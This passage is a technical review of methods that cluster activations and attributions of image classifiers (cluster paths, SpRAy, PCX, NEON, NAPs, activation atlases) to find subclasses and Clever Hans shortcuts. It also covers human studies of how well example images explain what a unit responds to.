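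PenDigits records the movement of a pen as someone writes a digit. The researchers used a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and updates one activation vector, so they followed clusters through time. Twos, threes and sevens begin in a shared cluster because all three start with a rounded stroke at the top right. Sevens split off once the stroke has gone far enough down, and threes later separate from twos. This is the most convincing of PathFinder's examples because readers can check each split against the part of the digit already drawn.

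### Paths on a planted colour cue

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) build on PathFinder and add measurements. In one experiment, they pasted a coloured patch onto photographs of cats and dogs, usually red for cats and blue for dogs. The network reached 96.5% accuracy on test images patched the same way but only 54% when they randomised the colours, so it had learned almost nothing about the animals.

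They then clustered four layers, using two clusters in each of the first three and three in the last. Of 10,000 images, 4,578 followed a path where all but two patches were blue, and 4,572 followed a path where all but about five were red. Another 847 followed a path with mixed colours and nearly equal numbers of cats and dogs. Grouping the images this way makes the patches easy to notice.

The paths alone show only that the activations separate the images by colour. Randomising the colours showed that the output depends on them. The pineapple case lacks a comparable test, which would involve removing the ropes from the photograph and checking whether VGG-16 still classified it as "swing". Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that paths reflect statistical correlation and do not guarantee causation.

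To test whether a path determines the network's answer, they also trained a classifier to predict the output of a five-class hair-colour network from the cluster numbers alone.

| Clusters available to the classifier | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Earlier layers only | 78% |
| All layers, 5 clusters in the final one | 81% |
| All layers, 10 clusters in the final one | 88% |
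| All layers, 15 clusters in the final one | About 90% |

With five clusters in the final layer, k-means matches the network's five-way decision in only 71% of cases, so even near the output it does not divide the activations as the network does. Using more clusters improves the match but multiplies the number of possible paths. High agreement can also be uninformative, because cluster numbers that merely repeated the predicted class would score 100%.

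Small changes to an image can alter its path through the clusters. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler shifted images by up to 5% of their width and height, 81% of the cluster assignments stayed the same and accuracy fell from 100% to 91%. They interpret changed paths as an early warning that the network's internal representation is drifting. Some of the changes may not indicate drift, since an image near a k-means boundary can switch clusters after a tiny movement.

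The paths are harder to inspect at larger scale. In a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered four layers and found 28,712 different paths for ImageNet. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images, and the rest of the images were spread across the other 27,712. To name the clusters, they asked a language model, gpt-4o-mini, which single visual motif distinguished each cluster, although some clusters may not have a single motif.

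### From one photograph to a claim about the network

A case study can establish that a pattern exists, such as the car falling into a truck cluster before the output, or some handwritten zeros passing through a cluster of sixes. It can also suggest a cause that nobody had thought to test. In the hair-colour network, for example, Kroeger and Bindschaedler found brown-haired people classified as blond on a path dominated by images with warm, earth-toned backgrounds. Changing only the background would show whether it caused the error.

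A case study can't establish how often a pattern occurs, particularly when the researchers choose which examples to publish. Konforti and colleagues show one misclassified car from CIFAR-10 and one misclassified tractor from ImageNet, but don't report how many errors had no clear explanation. A small random sample would provide much better evidence of frequency. If someone randomly selected 20 images that VGG-16 had misclassified as snowplows, replaced the pale background in each and saw the error disappear every time, they could say with 95% confidence that the background was necessary for at least 86% of such errors.

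## Scored comparisons: mixtures of activations against mixtures of attributions

The sand and pale backgrounds in these case studies point to a general weakness of clustering by activation. A network can respond strongly to scenery and still base its answer on something else, as Achtibat and colleagues objected. To see how this affects clusters, suppose the "dog" score is three times the activation of a muzzle channel plus a tenth of the activation of a grass channel.

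| Photograph | Muzzle activation | Grass activation | Contributions to the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 6.0 and 0.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 6.0 and 0.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 3.0 and 0.5 | 3.5 |

In activation space, A is at distance 1 from C and distance 5 from B, so a clustering algorithm would group A with C because both contain grass. In contribution space, A is at distance 0.5 from B and 3 from C, so the grass hardly affects the grouping. Several researchers have therefore clustered attributions, and one group has scored the two approaches against each other.

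### Clustering heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find classifiers that are right for the wrong reason. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

Their main example is also about horses. They trained an older, non-neural type of image classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs, and it recognised horses very well. But for some photographs, the LRP heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, on a tag naming the image's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When they removed the tag, the "horse" score dropped sharply, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

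Finding this by hand means looking through many heatmaps, and SpRAy automates part of the search. It computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups them by spectral clustering. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give one common version of this last step. It links each heatmap $h_i$ to its nearest neighbours with a similarity

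$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and computes the eigenvalues of $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ contains the similarities and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the sum of each row of $S$. If the heatmaps formed four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Weak links make them slightly larger than zero, so eigenvalues of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40 would suggest four clusters. The jump is called the eigengap. The first few eigenvectors then give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, and an ordinary algorithm such as k-means can cluster those.

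For horses, Lapuschkin and colleagues found four clusters. The relevance lay on the horse and rider in one cluster and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two it lay on the source tag, with portrait photographs in one and landscape photographs in the other. SpRAy also uncovered a shortcut the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps themselves. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make photographs square, which for aeroplanes was usually plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

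In both cases the clusters only suggested a shortcut, and editing the images confirmed it. Someone also has to decide which clusters are suspicious, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out about clustering relevances in general, whether at the pixels or inside the network. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy by plotting the coordinates from the eigenvectors for people to inspect, and calls choosing the number of clusters a critical decision.

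SpRAy also split the classifier's single source-tag shortcut into two clusters, because it compares heatmaps pixel by pixel and the tag was in different places. Spectral clustering doesn't produce a density, so it offers no direct measure of how unusual a new decision is.

### Mixtures of relevances

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, by Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, addresses both problems. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), clusters the relevances of channels inside the network. It sums each channel's relevance over all image positions, which discards the location, so a source tag counts the same in any corner. A Gaussian mixture then provides the density.

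PCX runs the training images of class $k$ through the network and uses LRP, or another attribution method, to calculate how much each channel contributed to the output for class $k$. If channel $i$ has total relevance $R_i$, its entry in the image's relevance vector is

$$\nu_i = \frac{R_i}{\sum_j |R_j|}$$

so the absolute values add up to one and one can read them as percentages. PCX fits a Gaussian mixture to these vectors separately for each class. Each component's mean $\mu_t$ is a prototype, which PCX displays using the nearest training images. A new image goes to the prototype whose Gaussian gives its vector the highest density, and the explanation is the difference

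$$\Delta = \nu - \mu_t$$

Positive entries are channels that this decision relied on more than is typical, and negative entries are those it relied on less. In one example, a network correctly recognised a flamingo with slightly lower likelihood than usual. Compared with the nearest prototype, which represented flamingos in water, the decision relied more on a water channel and, because the bird was rather pale, less on a red one.

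Normalising discards information about how strong the evidence is. Photographs A, B and C have normalised contributions of (0.92, 0.08), (1.00, 0.00) and (0.86, 0.14), so A is again slightly closer to C than to B. The effect is usually smaller with hundreds of channels, but two decisions that draw on the same channels in the same proportions will look identical even if one score is five times the other.

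### A two-neuron example

In the swimming dog example, suppose the muzzle neuron has an activation of 1.2 and a weight of 4 towards the "dog" score, and the water neuron has an activation of 4.0 and a weight of 0.5. They contribute 4.8 and 2.0. If the absolute contributions of all neurons add up to 10, PCX assigns the two neurons relevances of 0.48 and 0.20. The water neuron is more than three times as active as the muzzle neuron but has less than half its relevance.

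Let the class have two prototypes. Swimming dogs have mean relevances of 0.55 for the muzzle and 0.14 for water, and dogs on land have 0.70 and 0.02. In both components the standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.04, and for now the two neurons vary independently. The photograph's squared distance from each mean, measured in standard deviations, is

$$\left(\frac{-0.07}{0.10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.06}{0.04}\right)^2 = 2.74 \quad \text{(swimming)}, \qquad \left(\frac{-0.22}{0.10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.18}{0.04}\right)^2 = 25.09 \quad \text{(land)}$$

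The density under the swimming component is about 71,000 times the density under the land component ($e^{(25.09 - 2.74)/2}$), and PCX assigns the photograph to the swimming prototype.

The difference vector is $(-0.07, +0.06)$, so sorting by raw size puts the muzzle's shortfall first. But the muzzle is only 0.7 standard deviations below its mean, while water is 1.5 above, so the extra reliance on water is more unusual and should come first.

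The covariance can also reveal unusual combinations. Suppose that the two relevances have a correlation of −0.8 among swimming dogs, because a decision that relies more on water usually relies less on the muzzle. The photograph fits this pattern, and 23% of the component's images would be at least as far from the mean, with distance adjusted for the covariance. If the muzzle's relevance were 0.07 above its mean instead of below, the entries of the difference vector would have the same magnitudes, but only 0.2% of images would be at least as far from the mean.

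Unlike the responsibilities used so far, PCX's assignment rule leaves out the component weights. This makes no difference for this photograph. But suppose an image's density is ten times as high under a swimming component with a weight of 0.04 as under a land component with a weight of 0.96. PCX assigns the image to the swimming prototype, although that component's responsibility is only 0.29. The rule favours components with small weights, which helps with rare subclasses but overstates how common they are.

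### Five measures

Dreyer and colleagues compared mixtures of relevances with mixtures of activations on three ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. They scored both on five measures and averaged the scores over each network's layers.

- *Faithfulness* is a deletion test. The researchers take the nearest class prototype, switch off its channels one after another, starting with the highest value, and record how far the class score falls. A faster fall gives a higher score.
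- *Stability* is how similar the prototypes are when one fits them to different subsets of the images. The researchers fit five prototypes to each subset, match them up and compute the cosine similarity of each pair.
- *Sparseness* is high when a prototype concentrates on a few channels. The researchers measure how far its direction is from that of a vector with equal entries.
- *Coverage* is the share of images that the prototypes assign to the correct group. The groups are eight ImageNet classes from one animal family, such as eight kinds of cat, so guessing would score 12.5%.
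- *Outlier detection* tests whether images from five other classes of the same family get a lower likelihood than images from the eight known ones. The score is the probability that a random known image has a higher likelihood than a random outlier, so guessing would score 50%.

The table shows results for activations pooled over image positions in two ways, and for relevances from LRP's $\varepsilon$-rule, which adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. Each cell gives the results for VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, in that order.

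| Measure | LRP relevances | Mean activations | Maximum activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 11.4 / 12.2 / 24.0 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 |
| Coverage | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 |

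Relevances score clearly better on coverage, outlier detection and sparseness. Their coverage is 50%, 62% and 67% of the way from chance to a perfect score on the three networks, compared with 14%, 33% and 27% for mean activations. Activations give more stable prototypes than relevances on VGG and ResNet. On EfficientNet, relevances give more stable prototypes than mean activations but less stable ones than maximum activations.

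The standard errors for coverage and outlier detection are at most 0.5 points, but they are probably too small because Dreyer and colleagues treated their 49 scores as independent. The scores come from seven random selections of classes from each of seven animal families. The cat family has only 13 classes, so any two selections of eight share at least three classes, and usually about five. Even so, gaps of 25 points or more in coverage are far too large to be sampling error.

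### Does the relevance give away the class?

The large gap in coverage may have a less interesting cause. The appendix defines relevance through the output of a class $k$, so a relevance vector depends on which class the researcher chooses. If two photographs produce identical activations but the researcher computes relevances for "Persian cat" in one and "Siamese cat" in the other, the vectors will differ.

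For example, suppose two channels both have an activation of 1. Their weights are 3 and 1 towards "Persian cat", and 1 and 3 towards "Siamese cat". The relevances are (0.75, 0.25) for the first output and (0.25, 0.75) for the second. A mixture could separate these relevance vectors perfectly, although the activations are identical.

The effect on coverage depends on which output Dreyer and colleagues used for the test images, which they don't specify. Using the correct class would leak the answer directly into the vectors, while using the predicted class would leak in the network's own answer, which a user would also have. In the second case, the obvious baseline is to assign each image to the predicted class without the mixture. The three networks correctly classify roughly 70% to 78% of new ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They should do better on the coverage test, because its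 images come from the ImageNet training set they were trained on. This baseline would therefore probably match or beat the average coverage of the relevances. The same doubt applies to outlier detection, since an outlier's relevances may show that the network assigned it to another class.

Among the other attribution methods in the comparison, GuidedBackprop discards negative signals during the backward pass, and a composite version of LRP ignores negative contributions in convolutional layers. On VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, GuidedBackprop's coverage is 43.6%, 59.3% and 53.2%, and composite LRP's is 42.3%, 56.5% and 50.2%. Both are well below the $\varepsilon$-rule, which keeps the signs. This pattern would be expected if class information drives much of the coverage score, because negative contributions help distinguish one class's output from another's. The evidence isn't conclusive,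 because the signs may also help describe how the network used the image.

More fundamentally, coverage doesn't test what users want from PCX, which is to explain differences within a single label. The eight groups it uses are separate classes that the network was trained with labels to distinguish. A fairer test would use the merged classes of Nguyen and Kornblith and compute every relevance for the same broad class. Its subclasses would then share one output, so the choice of output couldn't reveal the subclass.

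### Faithfulness and stability scores

In the deletion test, the gap between relevances and mean activations is small, at about 10% on VGG, 8% on ResNet and 25% on EfficientNet, but many times the reported standard errors.

The scoring itself narrows such gaps. Dreyer and colleagues remove all the channels one at a time, so every order starts with the full score and ends at the same final score. Suppose three channels contribute 5, 3 and 2 to a score of 10. Removing them from largest to smallest lowers the score by a total of 5, then 8, then 10, an average drop of 7.7. The worst order lowers it by 2, then 5, then 10, an average of 5.7, or 74% of the best. A score that stopped after the first tenth of the channels would separate the methods more sharply.

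Relevances also have a built-in advantage in this test. In the last layer, where the class score is a weighted sum, switching off a channel changes the score by exactly its activation times its weight, which is also its relevance. Ranking channels by relevance is therefore the best possible ranking in that layer, and it approximates the best ranking in earlier layers. The test is useful for measuring whether a prototype averaged over many training images predicts which channels matter for a new image. But a high score is not evidence that relevances form meaningful subclasses, because they are computed from the same output that the test records.

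Activations benefit from a similar effect on stability. Their prototypes are close to uniform, and any two nearly uniform vectors have a high cosine similarity. If the sparseness score is one minus the similarity to a uniform vector, ResNet's prototypes of maximum activations have a similarity of 0.95 to that vector. Two such prototypes would have a similarity of about $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$ even if their deviations from uniformity were unrelated. For LRP relevances on ResNet, this baseline is at most about 0.40. The stability scores of 99% and 91% therefore have very different baselines. Sparse prototypes can also be stable, since GuidedBackprop scores 31% on sparseness and 99% on stability for the same network.

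### Mixture or k-means, and how many prototypes

Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether the Gaussian mixture improves on k-means when both use LRP relevances. They included an intermediate version that keeps the mixture's means but assigns images by ordinary distance, which isolates the effect of the covariances.

| Method | Coverage | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 55.7 / 62.8 / 66.9 | 69.0 / 76.7 / 77.6 |
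| Mixture means, ordinary distance | 56.1 / 63.9 / 68.6 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 77.7 |
| Full mixture | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 |

The mixture improves coverage by 0.7, 3.7 and 4.4 points. In outlier detection, nearly all the gain comes from the covariances, as expected, because an image can be at an ordinary distance from the mean but in an unusual direction. The covariances help most when there are few prototypes, and Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable when there are few images.

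These gains are small compared with switching from mean activations to relevances, which adds 32, 25 and 35 points of coverage. Class information may account for much of that difference, but in these experiments the choice of what to cluster still mattered more than the clustering algorithm.

Adding prototypes raises coverage, outlier detection and sparseness but lowers stability. It hardly changes faithfulness when the researchers remove all channels in turn, but raises it when they remove only the top 10%. A specific prototype seems to identify the few most important channels of a similar image better, while a broad class average ranks the remaining channels better.

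The prototypes for the class "fireboat" in VGG-16 illustrate the trade-off. A single prototype showed boats spraying water. With two and then four prototypes, boats that weren't spraying got their own, and the others were split by the strength of the spray. Separating out the boats that weren't spraying is useful for finding out whether the network can recognise a fireboat without the water, but the splits by strength may just divide a continuous range.

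### Explaining the cluster assignment

Attribution can also explain why an image belongs to a cluster, for example by showing which features of a photograph put it with the swimming dogs. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) do this in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* by rewriting the clustering model as a neural network and then applying a form of LRP to it. They call the procedure NEON, short for "neuralization-propagation".

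The rewriting is exact for k-means. For an image with vector $x$, the difference between its squared distances to a competing centre $\mu_k$ and to its own centre $\mu_c$ is

$$h_k = \lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2 - \lVert x - \mu_c \rVert^2 = 2(\mu_c - \mu_k)^\top x + \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$$

The squared terms in $x$ cancel, so each $h_k$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, as in a layer of neurons. A second layer takes the smallest $h_k$, or a smooth version of the minimum, because the closest competing cluster is the one that could change the assignment. If $x$ is an activation vector, one can place the original network's layers before these two and propagate the relevance back to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the photograph led to its cluster assignment.

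In the two-neuron example, the photograph's vector (0.48, 0.20) is closer to the swimming centre by 0.0723. If we measure each neuron from the midpoint between the two centres, the muzzle neuron contributes 0.0435 of this difference and the water neuron 0.0288. So K-means puts the photograph with the swimming dogs mainly because the muzzle has so little relevance.

Kauffmann and colleagues develop the method for k-means and its variants, but its starting formula also applies to a Gaussian mixture. They define the evidence for a cluster as the logarithm of the odds of belonging to it, and a mixture's responsibilities give those odds. If every component has the same covariance, each comparison between two components is again a weighted sum, now scaled by the variances. For the same photograph, the muzzle contributes 2.2 to the log-odds, water contributes 9.0, and component weights of 0.04 and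 0.96 subtract 3.2. The total is 8.0, which corresponds to a responsibility of 0.9997. Water now accounts for most of the evidence because its relevance varies much less within each component.

K-means and the mixture thus give the same assignment but different explanations for it, so such an explanation describes the clustering model as much as the classifier. If the components have different covariances, the squared terms no longer cancel and the first layer also needs products of activations. Kauffmann and colleagues also cover a clustering method closely related to the one in SpRAy, but the first layer then grows with the square of the number of images per cluster.

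However, NEON doesn't answer the original objection to activations. It can correctly show that grass determined an image's assignment even if removing the grass would leave the "dog" score unchanged.

### How reliable are the attributions?

A mixture of relevances inherits any errors in the attribution method, and the choice of method makes a large difference in the PCX results. On EfficientNet, coverage is 71.3% with LRP's $\varepsilon$-rule and 50.2% with the composite rule. Dreyer and colleagues describe a composite of this kind as established best practice for readable heatmaps, so a developer who chose the rule for readability would get much weaker clusters by this measure.

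Delzer and Bender tested clusters of attributions on a harder practical problem. They built small training sets in which a misleading feature almost always accompanied one class, as might happen with medical images from two hospitals. In one set, photographs of smiling people usually had a bold watermark, and the other photographs usually had a faint one. In the symmetric version of each set, the misleading feature matched the class in 98% of images. The 800 training images therefore included only eight exceptions per class, and the validation images included another two per class.

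Several methods for correcting such a classifier need to know which images are exceptions. Delzer and Bender ran these methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They conclude that SpRAy performs poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. The most consistently effective method in their comparison doesn't use group labels. It generates altered images that change the classifier's answer, has an expert or a second model check whether the class has really changed, and adds the misleading cases to the training data.

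The horse photographs were a much easier case, since a fifth of them had the tag and it occupied a small area of its own. Eight images out of 400 are little data for any clustering algorithm, including a Gaussian mixture. The study is evidence that rare shortcuts are hard to find by clustering attributions, but it doesn't show that clustering activations would work better, because it doesn't compare SpRAy with mixtures of activations.

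Heatmaps also have difficulty separating features that overlap in the image, such as the colour and texture of a background. Relevances from deeper layers can distinguish these features if different channels respond to them. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* recommends applying SpRAy to relevances inside the network to overcome limitations of input heatmaps, and places PCX in the same line of research. The paper shows a cluster of outlying images that all contain a plaster on the skin.

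Raw images are an important baseline here, as with the planted textures. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies spectral clustering to both the brain scans and their LRP heatmaps, and Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared clusters of heatmaps with clusters of raw images. The PCX evaluation does not include a raw-image baseline.

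### What each mixture can tell a user

With a mixture of activations, a user can see which differences between images the network detects, including those that don't affect its answer. A mixture of relevances narrows these to the differences that affected a particular output, as far as the attribution method can be trusted. For the swimming dog, it can show that water accounted for 20% of the relevance for "dog", compared with 14% for a typical swimming dog.

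Activation clusters can differ from relevance clusters, and the difference can indicate whether the network uses a feature it detects. Suppose chest X-rays with and without a drain form separate clusters by activation but not by relevance for "collapsed lung". Then the network detects the drain but probably makes little use of it for this diagnosis. If the X-rays also separate by relevance, and the drain's channels account for the difference, a doctor has good reason to suspect a shortcut and test for it by editing the images.

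Activations can also help someone repair the network. Deep feature reweighting, one of the correction methods that Delzer and Bender tested, retrains only the last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. It relies on the assumption that the earlier layers already extract the right features and that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. A mixture of activations could reveal that the network still distinguishes the right features, which a mixture of relevances for the faulty output could miss because they contribute little to that output.

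## Comparison with feature visualisation: what the images show and what viewers understand

The user sees training photographs whether the mixture describes activations or relevances. Feature visualisation instead shows an image optimised to activate one unit as strongly as possible, so the two methods show different parts of the unit's range.

Optimised images usually produce much higher activations than photographs, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) observed in *Don't trust your eyes*. An optimised image might drive the neuron in the earlier worked example to an activation of 8. The image would be typical of neither component, since 8 is more than 20 standard deviations above the mean of the wide component and even further above the mean of the narrow one.

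The photographs with the highest activations are at least real, but they also come from one end of the range, since the top nine in a class of 1,300 images are the top 0.7%. A mixture provides examples for every component, including the narrow one, where the neuron responds weakly. Two other methods also cover the full range without using Gaussians.

### Clustering whole-layer profiles

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, look for groups of inputs that produce similar activations across a whole layer. They pass a set of images through a trained network and reduce each channel of a convolutional layer to one or two numbers, such as its mean over all positions. They then divide each unit's activation by the largest absolute value it reaches on any image:

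$$\hat a_{i,u} = \frac{a_{i,u}}{\max_j |a_{j,u}|}$$

Scaling each unit's activations to between 0 and 1 stops units with large numerical ranges from dominating the distances, but makes the result sensitive to single images. Suppose a unit's activations lie between 0 and 1 except for one image at 10. After scaling, the ordinary images lie between 0 and 0.1, and the unit contributes at most 0.01 to the squared distance between any two of them, compared with up to 1 for other units. A Gaussian mixture avoids this problem because rescaling a neuron's activations doesn't change the mixture's responsibilities.

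The last step is clustering with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and determines the number of clusters itself. It leaves isolated points unclustered, whereas a mixture model assigns every image to a component. Bäuerle and colleagues set HDBSCAN to return the finest-grained clusters it finds, with at least five images each, and display the most stable clusters first.

The researchers applied the method to small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to three ImageNet classifiers. In the MNIST network, the first layer already separated handwritten 1s that lean left, lean right or stand upright. In a late block of ResNet50 V2, one cluster contained people holding fish. Some clusters in the output layer for fish classes also contained only people holding fish. The researchers checked the training images for the tench, a freshwater fish, and found that almost all showed someone holding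 it. This suggests that the network may have learned the context instead of the fish, which could be tested with photographs of tench under water.

The clusters depend on how one summarises each channel. An early layer of Inception V3 responded distinctively to images with an artificial white background. Clustering by channel means split these images into three clusters, while using both means and standard deviations put most of them in one. Clustering by channel maxima mixed them with photographs that merely contained bright areas.

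The number of images matters even more for finding subclasses. For the ImageNet networks, Bäuerle and colleagues mostly used 1% of the training set, about 12 images per class. A subclass that makes up a third of its class would have about four images, fewer than the minimum cluster size, and the swimming dogs, at 4% of their class, would average half an image. Running the method on a single class, as Bäuerle and colleagues suggest, can avoid this. Of 1,300 dog images, about 52 would show swimming dogs.

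### A formula for each range of one neuron

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) clusters the activations of one neuron at a time and describes each cluster in words. Earlier methods of this kind used only a neuron's top 0.5% of activations and searched for the labelled concept that best matched where they occurred. La Rosa and colleagues use k-means to divide all of a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and find a separate description for each.

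The descriptions are logical formulas of three concepts, joined by "or", "and" or "and not". The concepts come from ADE20K, a dataset of scenes in which people have outlined and named the contents. For a range from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, let $M(x)$ be the set of positions in image $x$ where the activation falls in that range, and let $S(x, L)$ be the positions that satisfy formula $L$. The search maximises

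$$\mathrm{IoU}(L) = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap S(x, L)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup S(x, L)|}$$

which is known as intersection over union. If a range covers 100 positions, the formula covers 120, and 20 positions belong to both, the score is 20 divided by 200, or 0.10.

Computing this for every candidate is slow. La Rosa and colleagues use the size and position of the labelled regions to calculate an upper limit on each formula's score, which lets them skip formulas that cannot have the highest score. In a test on the top range of 100 units, this reduced the number of formulas scored per unit from about 39,700 to 129, and the time per unit from over an hour to under two minutes.

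In ResNet18, the lowest activations usually had descriptions such as "black or blue or grey". Every range in untrained networks had the same kind of description, so the researchers treat it as the search's default for ranges with no particular content, which they call unspecialised. The table gives the share of unspecialised ranges among 128 randomly chosen units in a layer that follows a ReLU and in one that doesn't.

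| Activation range | ResNet18, with ReLU | DenseNet161, without ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% |

Without ReLU, activations near zero, in the middle of the range, are unspecialised. Strongly negative activations are as likely as strongly positive ones to have a specific description, but an image that maximises the unit shows nothing about the negative ones. With ReLU, the two lowest ranges often contain little to explain, but the third and fourth nearly always have a description. In some units, descriptions become more specific as the activation rises. One neuron, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Another had unrelated descriptions in different ranges, including a windmill, a closet and an amusement park.

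La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of the units respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with 31% in earlier work that examined only the highest activations. They warn that these judgements are subjective. The increase may also come largely from examining more of each unit's range. If each of five ranges independently had a 31% chance of an unrelated description, 84% of units would have at least one.

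The formulas also match the activations only loosely. In the highest range, the average score is 0.09, and the formula covers only 22% of the positions with activations in that range. The average is higher in the lowest range, at 0.27, mainly because both the range and its colour description cover much of every image. K-means divides even a continuous range, so a change of description between ranges doesn't establish that the neuron has separate modes.

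### Activation atlases

An activation atlas combines grouped activations with optimised images. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Shan Carter and colleagues arrange the activation vectors from a million photographs on a plane so that similar vectors lie close together, and divide the plane into a grid. They average the vectors in each cell and optimise an image to produce activations similar to that average.

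The result is a map that changes gradually, for example from animal fur to foliage. It covers combinations of channels that occur in real photographs, so it avoids choosing one unit and ignoring the others. But the grid cuts the plane at regular intervals, regardless of where the activations are dense, and a cell has no covariance or likelihood. Two distinct groups in the same cell become a single picture, which may resemble neither. A mixture component can also average over distinct groups, but the variety would be visible in the training photographs shown with it.

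### Can viewers predict how a unit responds?

Several research groups have tested how much people learn from the images these methods display. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants two photographs per trial, one that strongly activated a channel of the Inception V1 network and one that strongly suppressed it, and asked them to pick the one with the higher activation. To help them choose, participants saw either optimised images or other photographs from the extremes of the channel's range.

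In the main experiment, where guessing would give 50%, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. If we assume that participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with optimised images and 84% with photographs. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, experts did no better than lay people.

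That experiment also varied how many images participants saw. Their accuracy was 73% with a single high-activation photograph and 91% with nine high-activation and nine low-activation photographs. The corresponding figures for optimised images were about 65% and 72%. Mixture methods often illustrate a component with only the training image nearest to its mean, and these results suggest that viewers would learn more from several examples plus some contrasting ones.

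The low-activation images may, however, make the task easier without helping viewers understand the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a 2026 paper on vision models, gives an example of a trial that viewers can solve by elimination. The low-activation images make it obvious that the neuron doesn't detect corn, so viewers can choose the right answer without knowing what it does detect. The paper describes a control experiment that replaces the high-activation images with ones containing almost no information about the feature. If the task measured only understanding of the feature, accuracy should then fall to 50%. Elimination can't explain the whole advantage of photographs, though, because photographs also beat optimised images when Borowski and colleagues showed no low-activation images.

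Predicting the effect of a change to an image is harder. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph, each with a different part covered by a square in the average colour of the pixels it hid. They asked five groups of 50 participants, recruited online, which version activated the unit more.

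Participants who saw optimised images were right 67% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for those who saw photographs, partly blurred photographs or a mix of photographs and optimised images, and 60% for those who saw no examples. Always picking the version that left the main object visible would have scored 63%. Examples of either kind therefore helped a little, and photographs no longer had an advantage when participants were asked which part of an image mattered.

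### Away from the strongest activations

Both experiments tested people on photographs that strongly activated the unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with nine networks and 767 units. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. Photographs helped people more than optimised images did for every network where they compared the two. Average accuracy with photographs was about 80%. Newer or larger networks were no easier to understand than older ones.

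For two of the networks, they replaced the most extreme test photographs with less extreme ones and left the examples unchanged. With test photographs at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and nearly to chance when they were optimised images. Images at that percentile are still unusual, since only about 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs activate the unit more strongly. At the 95th and 85th percentiles, accuracy with photographs as examples fell further.

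This is the best evidence from viewers for describing a unit's whole activation range instead of only the top. Examples from the top gave people a poor idea of how the unit behaves at lower activations, where most photographs lie. But nobody in the experiment saw examples from the middle of the range. These might have helped, or they might have been too varied for viewers to see what they had in common. La Rosa and colleagues found many default descriptions at low activations, so it is plausible that examples from the lowest part of the range would be too varied.

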